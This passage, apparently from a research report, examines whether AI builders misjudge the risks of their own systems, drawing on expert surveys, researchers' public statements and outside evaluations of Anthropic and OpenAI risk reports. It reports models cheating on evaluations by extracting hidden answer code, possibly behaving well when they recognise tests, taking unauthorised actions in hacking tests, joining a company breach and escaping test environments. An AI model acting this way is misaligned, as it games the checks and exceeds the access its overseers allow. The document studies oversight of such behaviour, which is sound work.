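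The 46% is hard to reconcile with the 9% in the London survey. The questions differed, and Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers, so their percentages are weak evidence about practitioners in general. The gap is in the same direction in both surveys, and Loakman and Lin report that the Pew Research Center found the same in 2024, with American AI experts more optimistic than the public about medicine, the economy and education. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew also found that both groups wanted more regulation.

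Money may explain some of these differences. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners, but only 4% of the public, would let companies train AI on copyrighted work without consent. They suggest that practitioners' pay and careers could influence their views. But in the London survey, 43% of researchers in industry and 47% in universities wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, so working for a company seems to make little difference to researchers' views on consent.

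In a 2025 study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao and colleagues asked about AI's risks and benefits separately. They found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. This fits poorly with the affect heuristic, under which people who expect great benefits should see little risk. Another 21% of the scientists, but only 4% of the public, were positive about AI. If "positive" means seeing high benefits and low risks, about a third of the scientists who expected high benefits saw little risk, compared with about a sixth of the equivalent group among the public. The scientists may therefore lean towards complacency, although most of those who expected high benefits also saw high risks.

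### Company researchers and academics

Comparing researchers with one another removes some of the differences in training. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median estimate, 5%, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

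In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how strongly they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On average, industry staff agreed slightly more than academics. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

| What researchers said | Industry | Academia | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
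| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Median chance that AI better than humans at every task turns out extremely well | 12.75% | 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.27 | Field |
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
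| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

Industry researchers in the 2023 survey were a little more hopeful about the best outcome but no less worried about the worst. In the London survey, company employees were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This could be creator bias, but it could also come from knowing the technology or hearing complaints about their employer. The sectors did not differ reliably on several other questions, such as whether most people fail to understand the risks and whether computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

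Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Thinking about it may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. Field similarly found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. Many had barely heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The safety researchers in his sample strongly rejected the view that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57. They know the arguments best, but they also chose a career that depends on the risks being serious.

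The wording of a question can change these estimates by as much as any plausible creator bias. Grace and colleagues asked another random group only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans losing control of AI. Losing control is one of several ways AI could cause such a disaster, so this risk can't be higher than the total risk. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question.

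Low response rates add to the uncertainty. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, along with about 10% in Field's survey, 8% in Bao's and 7.6% in the London one. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share among everyone contacted could range from 6%, if none of the people who didn't respond held that view, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, and Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a large bias and found none. But a moderate bias could still hide a real difference between industry and academia.

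Two other gaps matter more here. "Industry" includes many companies that are not frontier developers, and in the London survey 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The surveys also didn't measure identification, since none asked researchers how far AI had become part of who they are, as Walasek and colleagues asked people about their Lego animals. Without that question, we can't tell whether the most attached researchers see more danger or less.

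O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the people closest to AI are the least certain about it, as MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts. But they did not survey executives or investors, who would have to be more certain for the prediction to hold.

### Inside the frontier developers

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed seven researchers at frontier AI developers, four who had left these companies, nine academics and five others for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). This is the nearest thing to a survey of the developers' own staff. The interviews covered AI that does AI research, which could speed up progress so much that people lose control of it. Twenty of the 25 participants called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

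Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Most of those who expressed little concern were academics. The opposite happened with nanomaterials, where the developers worried less than the toxicologists.

The interviewees offered several explanations. A former company researcher cited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", which would make people at the companies better informed. Others described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they want to please investors.

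The field seems to select for people who expect AI to be extremely powerful, rather than people who see little danger in it. They may expect both more good and more harm from AI. In the London survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or control (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Academics aren't a neutral comparison group either. One said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another said that a researcher who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. Some academics may therefore have kept their worries to themselves.

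AI researchers as a group have recently underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pride made them overrate the power of their technology. In 2022, surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date moved up to 2047. The company researchers' greater faith in AI's power may therefore have been partly a correct reading of the evidence, although we can't tell from the survey whether the people closest to the work were less surprised.

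In July 2026 many employees of these companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society "may need the option to buy time". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By September there were more than 1,300 signatures (Fortune, 2026).

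In *Pacing the Frontier*, the user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, which has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google is much larger than Anthropic, so willingness to sign clearly varied between companies. People who worry about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic, or working there may make people worry.

Signing the statement did not mean defying OpenAI or Anthropic, since both companies endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures don't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. In early 2026 an Axios newsletter judged that most people at these companies were still optimistic about steering AI without serious damage. Someone could hold that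 view and still sign, since the statement asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate halt.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun did much of the research behind modern AI and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They have similar reason to be proud of the technology, but they disagree sharply about how dangerous it is.

When people asked Hinton why he worked on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with what is "technically sweet". He had stopped saying this by the time he left Google in 2023, when he expressed regret about his own part in the work.

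Hinton's recent statements are more about what AI will do. In November 2026 he said it might turn out to be true that, in the words of TechRadar's headline, "we would have been better off never developing it". *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports that he also warned of a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Later that month he told Channel 4 News that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

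Hinton left Google more than three years ago, and his warnings have not weakened. That counts against the idea that his job was shaping his estimate of the risk, but both his knowledge of the field and his identification with it could last that long. His forecasts don't settle which of the two explains his warnings. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but hospitals still need radiologists. He overestimated his own field in that case, but he also came to think that he had underestimated how soon general-purpose AI would arrive.

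Bengio has given the most direct account of attachment affecting an AI researcher's judgment. In a 2023 interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he asked why he and Hinton had not worried earlier. He said that AI scientists' self-worth depends on believing that their work helps humanity, so they find it hard to accept that the work might be very dangerous. He believed that he had not wanted to think much about the danger, and that others probably felt the same.

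Bengio's account is close to what Feynman and Wilson said about Los Alamos. He describes avoiding the subject of danger rather than studying it and judging the danger small. Once he did face it, his estimate was high, at a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He gave his explanation after changing his mind, so hindsight may have affected it. We also can't tell from it whether researchers who remain unworried are avoiding the subject or have thought it through and disagree.

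LeCun thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field. His estimate comes partly from a low opinion of the technology that other people fear. He has long argued that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. This makes him a weaker example than he first appears of a builder who can't see the danger in his own creation, although he did have a conflict of interest because he worked for Meta until late 2025. The London survey found the same link among researchers who did not think human-level AI was inevitable. They seldom worried about existential risk and were five times as likely as other researchers to worry most about hype (10% against 2%).

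LeCun is more confident about his own alternative, a design that plans its actions to meet fixed objectives, and he says people could control it. Bengio founded an organisation in 2025 to develop a kind of AI that he considers safer, one that explains the world without pursuing goals. Both men rate their own design as safer than their rivals', as creator bias predicts, but each was also unlikely to choose a design he thought more dangerous. To tell whether creator bias affected their judgment, we would need to know what each man thought of his design before he adopted it.

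### Leaders who call their product dangerous

Altman has called superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes both. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

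These figures don't all describe the same event. "Really badly" could include disasters that most people would survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 AI experts in late 2025, counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing one within five years. They would presumably have given much lower figures for extinction. Axios adds that inside an AI company, "10%" can be a way of saying that people are very uncertain about a new technology.

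The leaders' figures are higher than the 5% median in the 2023 survey, but they are not unusual. A minority of researchers in that survey gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16%.

Two people with similar fears can also act differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, but stayed at the company. They apparently disagreed about what a worried person should do, so a lower risk estimate can't explain Hubinger's decision to stay.

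Leaders who stay often argue that AI will arrive whether or not they build it. Musk has made this argument, and Anthropic argues that it would be worse if China built it first. Hinton told Channel 4 News that it was good that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but its argument for carrying on did not convince him.

The argument depends on how much safer a company thinks it is than its rivals. Joining the race lowers the total risk only if:

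chance of winning × (risk if a rival wins − risk if this company wins) > risk added by speeding up the race

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival wins the AI race and 15% if this company wins. If the company has a 30% chance of winning, joining the race lowers the risk by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. If joining also makes everyone hurry, and that adds 2 points, the risk rises by 0.5 points overall. But if the company's leaders underestimate the risk from their own AI and put it at only 5%, the benefit appears to be 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points, and joining appears to lower the risk by 2.5 points overall. Leaders can therefore be alarmed about AI in general and still be biased about their own AI, which is where creator bias could do the most harm.

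There are reasons to doubt that the warnings are advertising. Some people think they are, because a product that could end the world must be powerful, and Axios notes that many saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is unlikely to attract investors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), from a group that campaigns on AI risk, finds that the leaders of Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of its parent company, Google, do not. If such talk sold products, Google's leaders would have reason to use it too. Advertising also doesn't explain Hinton's warnings, because he has no AI company to promote.

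Commercial and political interests explain leaders' changing policy positions better than they explain their warnings. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license AI developers. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to a later edition of the Future of Life Institute's indicator (2025). By July 2026 he was talking about the "need to pace" AI as models grew more capable. He was building the same technology throughout, so attachment to it can't easily explain why his advice kept changing. Over those years competition and politics changed, and new evidence about the models emerged.

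Other industry leaders reject the warnings. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton answered Huang and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, so Huang has a large financial reason to play down the danger, whatever he feels about the technology.

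### Three reasons a builder might warn

People who build AI and warn about its risks may simply know more about it than others do. Company researchers see new models before the public does, and one former company researcher who had seen the progress firsthand thought this explained much of the gap between company researchers and academics.

A sense of responsibility is another possible reason. Rotblat felt responsible for the bomb, and Hinton's regret suggests he feels something similar about AI. Feeling responsible should make a person more willing to speak, campaign or resign, but it doesn't necessarily change their estimate of the risk.

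The least flattering explanation is that the warning makes the builder feel important. Saying that one's work could end humanity implies that few people have ever done anything so significant. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said of Oppenheimer's remorse over the bomb that some people confess guilt to take credit for the sin. Feeling important could bias AI researchers by raising their estimate of what AI can do and by convincing them that they are among the few who can be trusted with it.

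A belief that flatters the person who holds it can still be true. Oppenheimer had helped to make a weapon that could destroy cities, whatever he felt when he said so. Academics who had built no frontier model also gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so self-importance is not needed to explain why people worry. Self-importance might explain why some builders give higher figures than other people who have the same information.

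The three explanations predict different answers to questions that researchers could ask:

| Evidence | If knowledge drives the warning | If responsibility does | If self-importance does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from colleagues who have the same information but built little of the system | Similar | Similar, but the colleagues feel less duty to speak | Lower than the builder's |
| The builder's response to good evidence that progress has stalled | Lowers the estimate | Lowers the estimate and feels relieved | Feels disappointed and looks for reasons to doubt it |
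| The builder's view of a rival's equally capable system | Equally dangerous | Equally dangerous, but less their own fault | Less powerful, or less safe in the rival's hands |
| The builder's short-term forecasts of what AI will do | Fairly accurate | No particular error | Too high |

How researchers respond to a setback may reveal the most about their attachment to their work, as it did with Teller's first hydrogen bomb design. A researcher who sincerely fears AI should be glad to hear that it has stopped improving. One who is disappointed may still be right about the danger, but part of them wants AI to be as powerful as they say.

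Forecasts are easier to check. If no large-scale AI incident happens by the end of 2027, Hinton's warning of one will look too pessimistic. One forecast proves little, so researchers would need to compare many forecasts from the same people with forecasts from equally informed people who built less of the technology.

The comparison between colleagues would require a company's help, because only the company knows who worked on which part of a model and who saw its test results. Staff might not tell their employer whether they think its product could kill everyone, so an outside research group could hold the answers and match them to the work records without showing the company anyone's individual answers.

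## How AI developers' safety judgments compare with outside checks

Outside evaluators who checked AI developers' risk assessments in 2025 and 2026 mostly agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they often thought the developer had not proved it, and when they disagreed, the developer's assessment was usually more reassuring than theirs. The companies' decisions were more mixed. OpenAI twice paused training of some of its most capable models and shelved a release, while Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. Accidents, test results and competition mostly explain these decisions, and it is hard to identify the influence of attachment in any one of them.

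### Who tests, who reports and who decides

The developer's own staff do most of the testing before a release. They measure whether the model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and whether it could do AI research by itself. They also look for misalignment, when a model acts against its developers' intentions. Then they compare the results with thresholds the company set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the GPT-5.6 models "High", the level below "Critical", in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It rates them below High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

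Anthropic also publishes broader risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. Two other researchers, including Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of it, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote an external one.

An AI company's leaders make the final decision on whether to release a model. Under the policies in force in 2025, OpenAI's leaders took advice from an internal safety group, and Anthropic's chief executive decided together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the safety policy. Outside evaluators could criticise a release but not block it.

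### Five assessments that METR checked

| METR's review | Question | Developer's answer | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage? | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought some conclusions might be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Could Claude Opus 4.6 do so? | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
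| May 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Risk very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| June 2026 | How far could GPT-5.6 Sol automate AI research? | Below High | Below Critical |
| November 2026 | Could Anthropic's models of July 2026 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Risk low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |

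METR's criticisms all suggest that risk could be higher than claimed. That is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a reviewer who has to check a claim that risk is low will mostly look for ways the claim could understate it.

Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as hiding flaws in code or spoiling safety research. Bowman and colleagues argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR's evaluators agreed with the first point and mostly agreed with the other two in their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Their main objection was that a model might follow a bad goal without stating it in its written reasoning, so tests that look for it there could miss it.

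METR (2026) worried that Opus 4.6 might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught. It said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident in its conclusion.

METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it released the model, because those weeks of public use came after the release. A few weeks without incident are also better evidence about what a model can do than about the risk of a rare disaster, just as one harmless bomb test was weak evidence about the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

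### A survey of 16 employees

The pair from May 2026 includes the most detailed record of how a developer reached a reassuring answer. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of whether it could work by itself, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

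METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes flaws in the staff survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. The questions in the table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge such things well, given what it had learned from randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' work.

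Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to the miscount, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

A one-sided check like this can bias a survey even if every correction is right. Suppose one in five answers is a misunderstanding, among both the reassuring and the worrying ones. Then about two of the 11 reassuring answers and one of the five worrying ones would be wrong. Checking only the worrying answers would lower the count of worried employees from five to four, while checking all 16 would raise it to six.

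METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations. If METR (2026) had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic doubted the employees who said its model might be able to do a researcher's job. Pride in the model doesn't explain this well, since proud builders should be quick to say that it can. The company had more practical reasons to prefer a "no", because a "yes" would have required a more thorough risk report. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the threshold applied.

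### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR about how much AI was speeding up its own research by August 2026. Publicly, the company described a large speed-up that was less than a doubling. In the private report, its best estimate was a factor of slightly under two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower, but it conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

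In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

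The company was less certain in private than in public. A conflict of interest could explain the difference, but so could the ordinary shortening of a long document. Attachment is a worse explanation, because it should distort private beliefs too. The company could also have had a financial reason to play a doubling up or down, since it would alarm regulators but might impress investors.

METR's own estimate came from a longer investigation. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions to the acceleration are additive, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.8, and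 Anthropic's public statement could have been literally true. However, different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI R&D to accelerate much, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more. The company was therefore closer to METR's eventual estimate than these outsiders had been, as one would expect if insiders know more.

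Anthropic's reasoning could still be poor. It once argued that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. An outside researcher replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if staff really were working four times as fast, ten times that would be a fortyfold gain, which should much more than double the pace of progress. If he is right, Anthropic was underestimating how close it was to its own warning threshold.

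### When the outsider can't measure either

An outside test may settle little, as METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

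METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was below Critical for self-improvement. OpenAI had made the stronger claim that Sol was below High. A model between the two thresholds would fit METR's conclusion but not OpenAI's, so METR did not really check the company's rating.

Outside reviewers can be too easily reassured as well. METR also found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported it. Fortune (2026) later reported that Sol had been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had mainly tested what Sol could do, not whether it would stay where it was supposed to.

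METR's work on Anthropic's models also depended on company data. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If builders are biased in choosing or interpreting such data, the outside review may be biased in the same way.

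Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions that models took without permission during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Two involved Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. That month Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". That rating is compatible with the test results, because a model can misbehave often in small ways and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

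Developers don't always play down what their models can do. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a worrying rating on biology, and outside testing supported that rating. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes Sol as highly capable on every relevant benchmark when tested with OpenAI's biological safety filters switched off.

### What companies leave out of the record

AI companies decide which outside evaluators get access and often what those evaluators may publish. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February research assessment, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR says neither company made it change a conclusion in those reviews. But it warned readers not to treat its evaluation of Sol as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

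A veto would hide only the harshest reviews, so the published ones would look more favourable than the full set. But during the February review, METR was allowed to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

Redaction is a larger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). The evaluators say Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

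Revisions made during a review also hide some disagreement. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 23 problems with the pilot report, and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed some. A review should lead to such fixes, but anyone who compares only the final documents will underestimate how much the two sides disagreed at first. For the February 2026 assessment, METR published both its original and updated reviews, so readers can see the initial disagreement.

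The selection of companies is also uneven. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer, and all 12 cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models, tested without the companies' involvement. METR accepts no payment, though companies give it access and computing credit. Developers that let evaluators in are probably more confident in their safety work, or care more about it, than those that don't, so these pairs are likely to make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

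Some parts of a risk report may get no outside check. METR, for example, did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters, which it had missed for eleven months, and revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the error, but its staff had trusted a safeguard that was not fully working.

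### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures by a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. The company said its tests had not caught the failures, which appeared while staff were using the model. It paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

The Hugging Face breach led to a bigger pause. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of them on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that under the new rules, monitoring tools must raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run.

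OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after deciding that it could not "rule out" Critical hacking ability, as Axios first reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment test that a model has to pass before staff can use it.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the pause that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In late September Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests.

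These decisions count against a strong version of the claim that builders can't see danger in what they have made. OpenAI even deactivated one of its own unreleased models, which had played a key part in the Hugging Face breach. By contrast, people in Staw's experiment put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves.

Most of the decisions, though, followed an event that nobody could ignore. The planners of the Pacific bomb tests also corrected themselves quickly, but only after fallout had reached the islands. Breaking into another company creates legal and political trouble, so self-interest also favoured a pause. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence of good judgment, because a test result prompted it before the model reached the public. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by shelving the model, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

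### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. The company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on published risk reports, outside reviews, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry.

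An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company also cited a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it had learned a lot about the policy's shortcomings in two years of using it.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. On 18 November the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the center accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

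Anthropic does not cite a lower estimate of the danger among its reasons, so the decision looks like a change in advocacy and policy. It is hard to tell whether competition or money was the motive, because a pause lets rivals overtake a company and also reduces its sales. But a company worried only about rivals should welcome a pause that binds them too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call in September for the industry to slow down. Such a call is easy to make, and supporting a binding law would be stronger evidence that the company's concern is rivals rather than sales.

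Attachment could still influence the argument that Anthropic must keep up with its rivals, because that argument relies on Anthropic's AI being safer than theirs, and its own staff are poorly placed to judge that impartially.

### Whose safeguards are better

In August, after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is the closest thing to creator bias in these cases, because it shows the preference for one's own design that creator bias predicts.

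The British institute's tests give some reason to doubt Anthropic's confidence, because most of the unauthorised actions came from an Anthropic model. Anthropic had itself reported a model getting out of a closed test environment. But the institute's count isn't enough to rank the two companies without the number of tests each model went through, and a model may behave differently with its developer's safeguards in place. Anthropic may have known that its safeguards were better, or it may have been defending its reputation.

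Researchers could separate these explanations by giving safety staff at both companies the same full description of each company's safeguards and every known failure, then asking how likely each company's safeguards are to fail in the next year. If each group judged its own company's safeguards less likely to fail, at least one group would be wrong. Most of these staff probably hold shares in their company, so the researchers would also need answers from former staff who helped build the safeguards and have since sold their shares.

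## Ways to correct for builders' bias in safety decisions

As an illustration, suppose a developer reports that its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A regulator suspects that these odds are wrong by a factor of ten, but can't tell in which direction. The two possible errors don't cancel out, so the regulator shouldn't accept the figure on the assumption that they do.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Suppose the regulator thinks both errors are equally likely:

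- If the odds are ten times too low, the true chance is 10 ÷ (10 + 999), or about 0.99%.
- If the odds are ten times too high, the true chance is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 999), or about 0.01%.
- The expected chance is the average of the two, about 0.5% or 1 in 200.

That is five times the reported figure. The true figure is about nine in 1,000 higher if the developer has underestimated the risk, but at most one in 1,000 lower if the developer has overestimated it.

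| Odds wrong by a factor of | Expected chance | Compared with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 800 | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 1 in 600 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 1 in 200 | 5 times |
| 100 | 1 in 22 | 45 times |

The size of a developer's errors matters even when nobody knows their direction. If a developer could prove that its risk estimates were never off by more than a factor of two, the risk a regulator has to assume would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 800, with no change to the model.

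The correction depends on what the regulator believes about the error. It shrinks if the regulator thinks an overestimate is more likely, and with a factor of ten it disappears once the regulator is about 91% sure that the developer has overstated the risk. It also disappears if the error adds or subtracts a fixed amount, because a true chance that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in 1,000 still averages 1 in 1,000. The correction fails for large risks, since a reported 50% stays at 50% and a reported 90% falls to 73%.

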